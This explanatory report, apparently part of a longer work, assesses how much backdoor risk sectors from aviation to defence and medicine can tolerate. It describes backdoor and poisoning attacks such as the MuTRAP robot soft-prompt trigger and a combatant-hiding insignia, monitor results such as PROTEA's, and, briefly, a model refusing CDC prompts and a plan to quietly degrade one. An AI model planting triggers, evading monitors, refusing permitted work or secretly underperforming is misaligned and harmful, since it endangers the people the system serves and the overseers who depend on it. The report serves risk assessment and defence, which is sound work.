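If both computers run the same backdoored model, one trigger can disable them together, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities no longer gives the chance that both fail. The FAA already treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not excuse a shared backdoor by calling it improbable.

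The FAA also has rules for hidden failures, which give no sign when they occur. Manufacturers must eliminate the serious ones where practical and otherwise limit how long they can go unnoticed. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. This works for a stuck valve because a test before the first flight of the day can find it. No check reliably finds backdoors, so one could stay hidden for as long as the model is in service.

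### The same backdoor against each limit

To compare the limits, suppose that a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of containing a backdoor that somebody triggers, and that the harm in the first column always follows. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented. The last column shows the factor by which the operator would have to reduce the risk to meet each limit.

| Harm | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
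| One particular worker dies | 1 in 1,000 a year | At the limit |
| One particular member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 times too high |
| An industrial accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | 5 times too high |
| An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year crashes | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | About 330 times too high |
| A SIL 4 system in continuous use fails dangerously | 1 in 100 million per hour | About 11 times too high |
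| A bank's losses exceed its capital | 1 in 1,000 a year | Uses the whole allowance |
| An office loses a week's work | No fixed limit | Depends on cost and benefit |

For the aircraft, the yearly chance divided by the flying hours gives

$$\frac{1/1{,}000}{3{,}000}\approx 3.3\times 10^{-7}\text{ per flight hour}$$

Meeting the target would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 330,000. A risk that the table shows at its limit is still a problem for the operator, because ordinary faults count toward the same limit.

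The answers also depend on how many people are exposed, because HSE's individual limits apply to the risk each person faces. If the model controls a care robot in one person's home, that person's risk is ten times the public limit. If the backdoor would instead kill one of a factory's 1,000 neighbours at random, each neighbour's risk is 1 in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. Averaging over a fleet of aircraft can also make an attack look acceptable. An attack that destroyed only one aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 would add about one crash per three billion flight hours, which is within the FAA's numerical limit, although the rule against single failures would still forbid it.

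An operator who can't lower the chance of a backdoor can lower the chance that it kills somebody:

$$P(\text{death})=P(\text{backdoor triggered})\times P(\text{death}\mid\text{backdoor triggered})$$

An emergency stop with no AI in it could prevent the death in the example. At safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the stop fails in fewer than 1 in 10 emergencies, which reduces the risk to less than the public limit of 1 in 10,000. At SIL 3, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000, which reduces the risk to less than 1 in a million. An operator can therefore use a model of uncertain origin in some dangerous places, as long as neither the model nor the attacker can switch off the stop.

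Industries differ as much in the burden of proof as in their numerical limits. The FAA expects a manufacturer to provide convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur, while an office manager can act on a best guess. Nobody has such evidence for a backdoor, although the true chance of a triggered one might be 1 in 10 million, which would meet every limit in the table without extra safeguards.

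### Power stations and factories

In December 2025, CISA and its partners, nine security agencies from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies say AI can save money and improve decisions in these systems, but they warn that models of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. Both can happen by accident, and an attacker could use a backdoor to cause a bypass on purpose.

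IARPA warns in its final report on TrojAI, quoted by Sawers, that a hidden Trojan in energy production could cause "catastrophic power outages". A hostile state would have an obvious motive to plant one and might be willing to wait to use it, as the Volt Typhoon hackers were. HSE observes that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. That distinction would be hard to apply to a backdoor meant for wartime, because the operator would assess the system in peacetime, while the backdoor was inactive.

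A chemical plant can accept more uncertainty about a model if a separate system can shut the process down safely. An electricity grid benefits less from this protection, since a shutdown may be what the attacker wants. The grid operator also needs to be able to keep the power on without the model, using conventional software or manual control.

The risk is much easier to accept if the model only gives advice that somebody can check. When a model recommends servicing a pump, an engineer can check the advice against the pump's sensor readings, and a wrong recommendation usually wastes some money. If the model sets the pump's pressure directly, the pump needs a relief valve or a similar safeguard that works independently of the model.

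### Aircraft and cars

Operators can often make a factory safe by stopping it. Rausand points out that in some situations equipment is safe only while something keeps it under control, and an aircraft in flight is one of them. If a model were part of the flight controls, the aircraft would need a backup that could fly it without the model and did not share the model's weights.

The model would also need a documented history. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the manufacturer defines the system's requirements and verifies that the design meets them. A manufacturer that downloads a model has not seen its training data and would struggle to do this. A downloaded language model is therefore unsuitable for flight controls today, even if it performs perfectly in tests.

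The same model could be acceptable in the passengers' entertainment screens. The FAA has no probability requirement for failures that do not affect safety. The manufacturer still has to show that a fault in the screens cannot spread to safety-critical systems.

A car has more options than an aircraft because it can usually slow down and pull over. Its anti-lock brakes and airbags also have their own safety systems. But Sawers describes how a backdoored image model could recognise stop signs correctly until a particular pattern appears, then classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Putting that pattern on one real sign would endanger every passing car that used the model, and a single software update could install the model across a whole fleet. A driver can tolerate a music assistant of uncertain origin, but to recognise signs the car needs another source of information, such as a map of stop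 signs.

### Robots and the toy-hand experiment

*Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, October 2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University in New York. A robot had instructions to put a plastic apple on a board and cut it. When the researchers added a trigger to the command, the robot made the cutting motion on a model of a human hand.

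*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. Many robots send their instructions to a general language model on a central server, which returns a list of steps such as "find knife" and "grab knife". To adapt the general model to kitchen or warehouse work, developers train a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that accompanies each instruction. The researchers put the backdoor in the soft prompt and left the central model clean, so inspecting that model would not have revealed it. An attacker could do the same by supplying the training data for the soft prompt or offering to train it. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Patel that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may rely on an outsider who does.

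The team tested the attack on seven language models, with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, the models produced the complete harmful sequence in 97.3% to 100% of tests. Accuracy on instructions without a trigger was 99.4% to 100%. The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base and a toy knife, with the invented word "herical" as the trigger (Patel gives it as "CF"). It showed that a robot can carry out such a plan but did not give a success rate for physical robots.

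In a household simulator, five clean robot planning systems completed between 37% and 69% of their tasks on average, and the backdoored versions completed between 45% and 71%, so the backdoored robots would not have seemed unusually bad at these tasks. The clean systems' scores also show that such planners often fail without any attacker.

Al Nahian and colleagues designed the attack to have several triggers so that the attacker would not have to keep repeating one strange word. They argue that this would also weaken scanners that look for a single trigger, though they left tests of defences for later work. With ten triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, which a user would soon notice. The team's own method reduced this to 2.5%. The attacker still needs to get a trigger into the robot's instructions, which is harder in a private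 kitchen than in a restaurant where strangers can type notes on an order.

In *PROTEA*, some of the same researchers (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) built a defence in which a second language model judges the robot's plans. To test it, they invented 91 harmful behaviours, such as putting detergent in a coffee machine, and inserted them into ordinary household plans. In the simplest version, where the judge read the whole plan once, the weakest of six models caught 50.7% of the harmful plans and the strongest caught 95.5%. At least 90% of the plans that each model flagged were harmful.

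The full version of PROTEA checks a plan one step at a time and keeps track of the objects involved, which helps with harm that builds up gradually. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has already put somebody's medicine in it. Checking step by step helped the three weaker judges find more harmful plans. The three stronger judges detected about as many as before or slightly fewer, and they raised more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were actually harmful fell from 93% to 69%. That share would be much lower in a real kitchen, where almost every plan is harmless.

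In the earlier example, a care robot has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing its owner, which is ten times HSE's limit for the public. To meet that limit, a judge would have to catch at least 90% of the harmful plans, and only two of the six models did so in the simple version. None came close to the 99.9% needed for a risk of 1 in a million. The tests used plans that the researchers wrote, not plans from a robot under the MuTRAP attack, so the real detection rate could be different.

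Some newer robots may not produce a plan that can be checked. *TrapVLA* (2026) presents a backdoor for models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Written triggers make the robot fail in ways the attacker has chosen. For dangerous robots, a limit on the arm's force and an emergency stop are better protection than a second language model because they don't depend on interpreting the robot's plan, but they would not stop a robot from throwing away medicine.

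### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to manipulation of the pretrained components used in training, which the Act calls model poisoning. The duty covers the system's whole life, so a single check before sale is not enough.

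The Act sets no numerical limit on risk like aviation's one in a billion. Developers must declare their system's accuracy, but not the probability that it contains a backdoor. Their security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves much to interpretation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for matching measures such as cybersecurity to the level of risk.

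It is also unclear how far the article covers a dishonest developer. Its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly fits a stranger who poisons a dataset, but it poorly describes a company that plants a backdoor in its own product or an employee with authorised access. It better describes a separate company that supplied a poisoned base model.

The EU has postponed the duty by at least a year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply and software that screens job applicants. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I, which EU safety law already regulates. The Act largely leaves aircraft and cars to their own sectors' rules. Until those dates, a buyer who wants this protection has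 to put it in the contract.

### Software makers

A software company can usually bear its own losses from a backdoor in a coding agent, because its staff can inspect code before release and withdraw a bad version. But its customers may suffer harm that the company cannot reverse. SolarWinds, for example, could not undo the break-ins that followed its compromised update.

The company's tolerance should therefore depend on who uses its products. Rausand explains that under IEC 61508, when one system performs several safety functions, the strictest requirement applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. By analogy, a company that uses one coding agent for both a puzzle game and a water plant's control software should hold the agent to the water plant's requirements, or keep the two projects completely separate. For a company that makes only puzzle games, ordinary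 code review and an agent without access to passwords may be enough.

### Customer service, marketing and office work

Backdoors are most tolerable in work where nobody can die, somebody checks the result and the company can repair the damage. A customer-service chatbot can meet these conditions even if it handles money. Suppose a backdoor makes it approve every refund request that contains a secret phrase. If the payment software, which contains no AI, caps total refunds at $5,000 a day and the company notices after two days, the loss is at most $10,000. If the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 a year, the average loss is at most $10 a year.

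The risk of a backdoor is harder to accept if a company's chatbot can read every customer's address and payment history. A thief would have a reason to attack, the company could not get the stolen records back, and much of the loss would fall on customers who did not choose the model. The company could reduce the risk by giving the chatbot access only to the record of the customer it is serving.

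Marketing is usually the least sensitive of these uses. Somebody reads an advertisement before it appears, the company can withdraw it, and few attackers would gain much from spoiling it. The main exceptions are agents that publish without review and those with access to customer lists. A company could lose more from one offensive post in its name than from many dull advertisements, so it is worth having a person check material before publication, even when checking drafts isn't worthwhile.

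For general office work, a manager can compare the average loss with the benefit. If a triggered backdoor would cost a company $200,000, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of that happening costs $200 a year on average, far less than most companies would expect to gain from a useful assistant. This reasoning works only for losses the company can survive. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $50 million averages $50,000 a year, which may look acceptable even if the loss would bankrupt the company. An assistant that drafts letters is unlikely to cause such a loss, but one that can read every contract or make payments might. Software that screens job applicants also needs more care, since the applicants bear the harm and may never learn why they were rejected.

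A risk that each company can bear may still be too large for the economy. If 100,000 companies use the same backdoored assistant and each loses $200,000 on the same day, they lose $20 billion in total. Each company can reasonably ignore that total when it chooses an assistant, so regulators and insurers have to consider it.

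## Defence and intelligence

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have less reason than anyone to tolerate a backdoor. Their opponents include states with skilled hackers, large budgets and a direct interest in making the model fail, and these states can wait years for a war. A defence ministry gains little from weighing the average loss from a backdoor against the model's benefits, as an office manager could, because its enemy would choose the moment when a failure did the most harm. The damage is also permanent, because a government cannot bring back people killed by mistake or make an informant's name secret again once a rival intelligence service has learned it.

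Sawers describes an example from IARPA, the American agency behind the TrojAI programme. Somebody has planted a backdoor in an AI system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians in images. The system labels a combatant as a civilian when a particular insignia appears, so enemy soldiers wearing it could evade automated surveillance.

This trigger costs about as much as a cloth patch. The attacker needs no access to the army's network, because the army's camera delivers the trigger to the model. Testers who ran the classifier on 100,000 ordinary photographs would find normal accuracy, because none would show the insignia. A different marker could make the system label civilians as combatants. However, soldiers who noticed that people with a certain patch went undetected could photograph the patch, test the model on it and stop using the model. The attacker might get only one good use out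 of the backdoor, which is a reason to save it for an important operation.

Miyazono gives examples of how a backdoor could affect systems that help commanders understand a battlefield. The name of a particular city could make a model unreliable or too dovish, and could bias its answers to every later question. A model that summarises intelligence could leave out certain facts, drawing troops into a vulnerable position. An officer would see only a cautious assessment or an incomplete summary, which models without backdoors also often produce.

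These examples are hypothetical. Miyazono also cites evidence that Russian-run websites publish propaganda specifically to influence AI training data. That suggests a state is already trying to get its material into the data, although slanted articles are much easier to produce than a working backdoor trigger.

### Why good performance in peacetime proves little

Soldiers learn to trust most equipment by using it. A radio that has worked every day for three years probably has no serious manufacturing fault. The same reasoning fails for a backdoor whose trigger appears only in a war. Bayes' rule shows why:

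$$\frac{P(B\mid n)}{P(\text{no }B\mid n)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{no }B)}\times(1-q)^n$$

Here $B$ means that the model contains the backdoor, $n$ is the number of days without a failure, and $q$ is the chance that the trigger appears on a given day. The formula assumes that a clean model would not fail in this way and that somebody would notice if the backdoor activated. If the trigger cannot appear in peacetime, $q$ is zero and the last factor is 1, so even ten years without a failure would not change the odds. If the trigger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each day, 1,000 days without a failure would cut the odds to about 37% of their original value.

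An army can raise $q$ by testing the model on material it would encounter in a war, such as real unit names, captured enemy markings and wartime message formats. It can also set the computer's clock forward, which would probably have exposed the SilentCall agents, because they behaved normally until the date reached 2026. But no exercise can include an insignia that the enemy has not yet revealed, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested. If the payload is a slightly misleading summary, nobody may notice it even when the trigger appears, so quiet days are weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

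### What government rules cover

Governments have responded to two separate dangers, data leaving the country and hidden behaviour in the model.

| Measure | What it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices, from January 2025 | Officials' prompts and files reaching a foreign company | Hidden behaviour in every other model |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026: ban on certain developers | Both dangers, by excluding suppliers | Tampering with the models it permits |
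| The same act: AI security policy and contractor requirements | Tampering, poisoned data and attacks through suppliers | How to find a trigger that nobody knows |
| US procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Sabotage and hidden functions planted by an adversary | Risks from suppliers who are not adversaries |
| US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Manipulation of a product by any person | How to tell whether it has happened |
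| UK code of practice on AI cybersecurity, 2025 | Data poisoning and other attacks on AI systems | Developers who decline to follow it |

Many of the early bans on DeepSeek were mainly meant to protect data. In January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies to stop using the service because information could cross the border and leak. The following month, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products and web services from their devices. Such bans keep officials' prompts off DeepSeek's servers. Running the downloaded weights on an isolated computer would do the same, but any backdoor planted in the weights would still work.

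The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, or by other developers with ties to countries such as China and Russia. It also bars contractors from using this AI in their work for the Pentagon. Other provisions require a department-wide policy on threats to AI, including model tampering and attacks through suppliers, as well as security requirements for contractors that cover data poisoning. These provisions are more relevant to backdoors than the ban is, because they apply to American models too.

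An older law, section 3252, describes a planted backdoor almost exactly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces it to 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier but provides no way to discover the unwanted function.

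Britain's voluntary code for AI developers lists data poisoning as a risk and recommends that they secure their supply chains and test their systems. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but this helps only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

Vetting the supplier is a different kind of protection. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and the company's Claude models received the highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work. Such reviews can reduce the risk of a dishonest employee or a poorly secured server, but they do not show how a model will behave when it encounters a secret trigger.

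Miyazono has proposed a $250 million pilot to test directly whether outsiders can poison commercial AI models. He models it on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that probed American military networks and civilian infrastructure and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command. One team would put harmless, detectable poison into sources of training data and try to demonstrate its effect on released models by day 180. Success would show that an outsider's poison can reach a commercial model, which laboratory experiments don't test because the researchers add the poison themselves. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because new text can take longer than 180 days to reach a released model.

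### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used both supply-chain laws against Anthropic, an American company. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Much of the litigation concerned free speech and fair procedure, but part of it was about whether a supplier could alter or disable a model that the armed forces were using.

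Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Anthropic replied that it had no such control. It supplies a finished model that runs on systems it cannot enter, so it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, said the government had offered no evidence to the contrary.

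The government's argument then changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model.

The second argument is technically much better than the first. A supplier without access to a delivered model cannot switch it off, but it could have planted a rule before delivery that made the model fail on a certain date or at the mention of a certain country. According to Lin's ruling, the Pentagon tests models with prompts that imitate real work and compares the answers with those of other models and people. This is a good way to find a model that has become worse, but it would probably miss a rule that has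 not yet been triggered. Lin noted that the government's record never explained why testing would be insufficient. The government could have given the good explanation that even TrojAI's specialised detectors have difficulty finding backdoors in large language models, but this would have applied to every supplier.

Judge Lin wrote that many defence technology companies could slip unwanted functions into their updates, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. On 27 August she ruled that section 3252 is directed at "covert acts or hacks" rather than open disagreements about a contract. She found no articulable basis for expecting Anthropic to sabotage its model, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

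On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the 2018 law. That law covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, said the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude so that it could not perform national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models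 shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions Lin reached under the narrower law in the California ruling.

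The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even without intent to sabotage. Two episodes give this argument some support. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice. After the Pentagon had applied its label, Anthropic also had a short-lived plan to quietly make Claude Fable 5 less useful on one subject.

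A contractual restriction is far easier to manage than a backdoor because the buyer can read it, test for refusals and choose another supplier before a war starts. Neither court found that Claude contained a backdoor or that anyone had tried to plant one. The case is good evidence that an army can become too dependent on one company's decisions, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that commercial models contain hidden triggers.

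Lin's ruling set aside the label under section 3252, but the one under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

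Meanwhile, the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers. In September, it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It had already added ChatGPT and Grok to a general-use portal that offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

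Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to halt the Pentagon's work, but it does not make a backdoor less likely. If each of three models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one model did would be about 3 in 1,000. The chance that all three did would be one in a billion if the risks were independent, but they are not fully independent because developers train on much of the same web text. The extra models are useful mainly if staff can switch between them quickly when something goes wrong.

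### Whether a model's nationality should count

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work on request. Sawers reports that security analysts often cite such obligations when discussing whether to trust software from countries whose governments can influence private companies. The United States, Britain and Australia have banned or restricted equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their telecommunications networks over similar concerns. Another country's defence ministry cannot tell whether Chinese officials have made such a request of a model's developer, and the developer may be unable to refuse or disclose one.

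Matsuoka, by contrast, does not count a developer's nationality as evidence that a particular file contains a backdoor. Even what CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 may be an accidental result of training.

A government that accuses a company of planting a backdoor needs evidence about the model itself. But a ministry choosing a targeting system can turn down a supplier without accusing it of anything. Since no test can establish that a model has no backdoor, the ministry has to consider who could have tampered with it and why. A law that obliges the developer to help a likely enemy is relevant to that decision, even though it wouldn't prove that any particular model had been tampered with.

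The same reasoning can count against American models abroad. At a meeting in February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. His threat concerned the terms of use, not a hidden rule, and Anthropic challenged the government's later actions in court. A Chinese developer would have much less hope of resisting its government that way. But a defence ministry in Europe or Asia that relied on an American model would still have good reason to ask what the developer might do under similar pressure.

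Banning foreign models closes only one of the routes to a backdoor. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a hostile government has made one of its own developers plant a backdoor. Suppose also that any model, wherever it comes from, has a 1 in 500 chance of containing one through poisoned web text, a recruited employee or tampering after release. The foreign model's total risk is then

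$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.002)\approx 1.2\%$$

The ban removes about five-sixths of the danger, but the 0.2% risk that remains with a domestic model would still be far too high for a weapon whose failure could kill civilians. If the risk from the other routes were 2%, the ban would reduce the total only from about 3% to 2%.

A ban on foreign models is also difficult to enforce. An agency could buy an American product, such as Cursor's Composer 2, without realising that it was built from Chinese weights. An altered copy of an American open-weight model might also get past the ban, because it would still carry the American model's name. IARPA's report, as quoted by Sawers, calls for heightened security around open-weight models in critical systems because the organisations that integrate them have "little to no control over the training pipelines". A ministry that bans foreign models still needs to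 get permitted ones directly from the developer and check that nobody has changed them.

### Weapons, intelligence and paperwork

Military work ranges from missile guidance to travel claims, and the law already makes some distinctions. Section 3252 covers sensitive systems, such as those that support intelligence work, command forces or form part of a weapon. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. The appeals court, however, allowed Hegseth to make what it called "a clean break" under the 2018 law instead of examining every possible use of Claude by each major contractor. That would be slow and expensive for an organisation of the Pentagon's size. But a risk assessment for backdoors should distinguish a letter-writing assistant from a targeting system, which a blanket exclusion largely fails to do.

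| Use | What a hidden rule could do | When the risk might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targeting | Hide an enemy or select the wrong target | Only if independent controls prevent the harm even when the model is completely wrong |
| Intelligence analysis | Leave out or distort reports on one subject | If analysts can search the original reports without the model, and the model cannot send data out |
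| Logistics | Misdirect supplies at the start of a war | If staff can run the supply system without the model |
| Routine paperwork | Insert errors or leak personal details | On much the same terms as in a civilian office |

Human approval of attacks protects against some errors much better than others. If a backdoor makes the system label a civilian as a combatant, the officer who must approve the attack has a chance to stop it. In IARPA's example, the system labels a combatant as a civilian, so the officer may never see the case. A second sensor that detects weapons or vehicles without the same image model would help, because the insignia that triggers the backdoor would probably not fool both. If a weapon can attack without approval, confining it to a fixed area would limit the harm, provided the model could not change the boundary. Anthropic said during the dispute that AI is not yet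 reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that would apply even if no model had a backdoor.

Running an intelligence analysis model on a classified network with no internet connection makes it much harder for the model to send secrets out, but it could still leave out important information, and occasional checks are a weak defence against that. Suppose a model discards 10,000 reports a day as unimportant, and a backdoor makes it discard five that reveal an enemy's preparations. An analyst who rereads 100 of the discarded reports at random has only about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. Using ordinary software to search all the discarded reports for important places and units would be more likely to find them. Analysts could also have a second model from another developer sort the same reports, then examine those on which the two models disagree.

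Sending spare parts to the wrong depot in peacetime causes a few days' delay and some expense, but the same mistake across hundreds of shipments in the first week of a war could leave units without ammunition, and a correction might come too late. An army can use a model to plan its supplies if it keeps separate stock records and its staff regularly practise planning without the model.

A commercial assistant is about as acceptable for routine letters and forms as it is in a civilian office, as long as it has no access to operational systems. The main exception is paperwork that reveals more in bulk than in any single document. One soldier's travel claim is of little use to an enemy, but a model that processes all of a brigade's claims could reveal where the brigade is going.

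## Medicine

Fewer people would gain from sabotaging a hospital's AI than an army's, but the sabotage could still kill patients, and it could be mistaken for ordinary medical error. How much scrutiny a model has had depends on its use. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually oversee software that reads scans, sets doses or monitors vital signs as a medical device. A general language model that drafts notes, summarises records or answers questions is often not covered by the device rules.

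American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach further. It will not enforce the rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI. It acknowledged that some or all current uses in healthcare may lie outside its focus but did not say which, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

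### Who would attack a medical model

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that the most likely attacker of a regulated device is someone with ordinary access to its training data, such as a radiology technician, a pathology staff member or a data analyst. Such a person might want to sabotage an employer, help a competitor, make money or harm a particular group of patients. In one hypothetical case, an insider adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in some demographic groups. In another, a state or a supplier's employee poisons a model that 50 to 200 institutions use.

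Most people with these motives have easier options than a backdoor. An insider who wants to hurt one patient can alter that patient's record. Criminals can extort money from a hospital by locking its computers. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026) cites a 2020 attack of this kind that forced a German hospital to divert patients. A backdoor would mainly suit someone who wanted the harm to look like ordinary error.

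Attackers have more ordinary motives for targeting general models. A company could profit from steering recommendations towards its drug or clinic, and a campaigner against vaccines could post false claims where developers collect training text. Thieves want medical records, and the Back-Reveal attack used the names of common drugs to trigger the theft of carers' data. However, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, prompt injection is often a more pressing problem than poisoning, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

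Abtahi and colleagues also imagine fake patients reciting scripted histories to doctors who use AI note-takers. The false notes would enter the medical record, and later the training data of other models. They estimate this would cost $50,000 to $200,000, but have little confidence in the scenario, which has no precedent.

### Why accidental triggers may matter more

A model can acquire a trigger by accident, without an attacker, if its training data is uneven, which is common in medicine. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warns that a model can learn features of its training data that are unrelated to the disease, especially when different patient groups come from different sites. For example, if a hospital with very sick patients uses a scanner that leaves a faint mark on its images, the model may learn to treat the mark as a sign of illness. It could then underestimate the same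 illness in a patient scanned elsewhere.

With language models, the wording of a request can have a similar effect. In the preprint *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a list of 550 common drugs to write requests that treated a brand-name drug and its generic version as different medicines. They found that models often complied and produced false medical information, even when they had the information needed to recognise the mistake. A worried patient could easily make such a request by accident.

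Faults like these appear in models that nobody has attacked, whereas Matsuoka found no confirmed backdoor in the weights of any released model, medical or otherwise. The faults are probably the greater danger to patients today. The FDA recommends comparing a device's performance by sex, age, race, disease, clinical site and equipment, such as camera brand. If the trigger is one of these features, the comparison could expose it whether or not anyone planted it. The comparison would not expose a faint pattern that an attacker adds to selected images.

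### Experiments on medical models

Alber and colleagues showed in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that poisoned text can damage a medical language model without any trigger. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they made medical misinformation 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. Any user could receive the false claims, and testers could find them by asking about the affected subject.

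The team also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Because it checks the answer instead of looking for a trigger, such a filter could also catch a backdoor that spreads false medical facts. But it would miss a false statement about one patient, such as a missing allergy.

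In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted true backdoors in models that read medical images. A hospital with few labelled images can adapt such a model by training only a soft prompt, the part that carried the backdoor in the MuTRAP robot attack. An attacker could offer to train the prompt for the hospital or publish a ready-made one.

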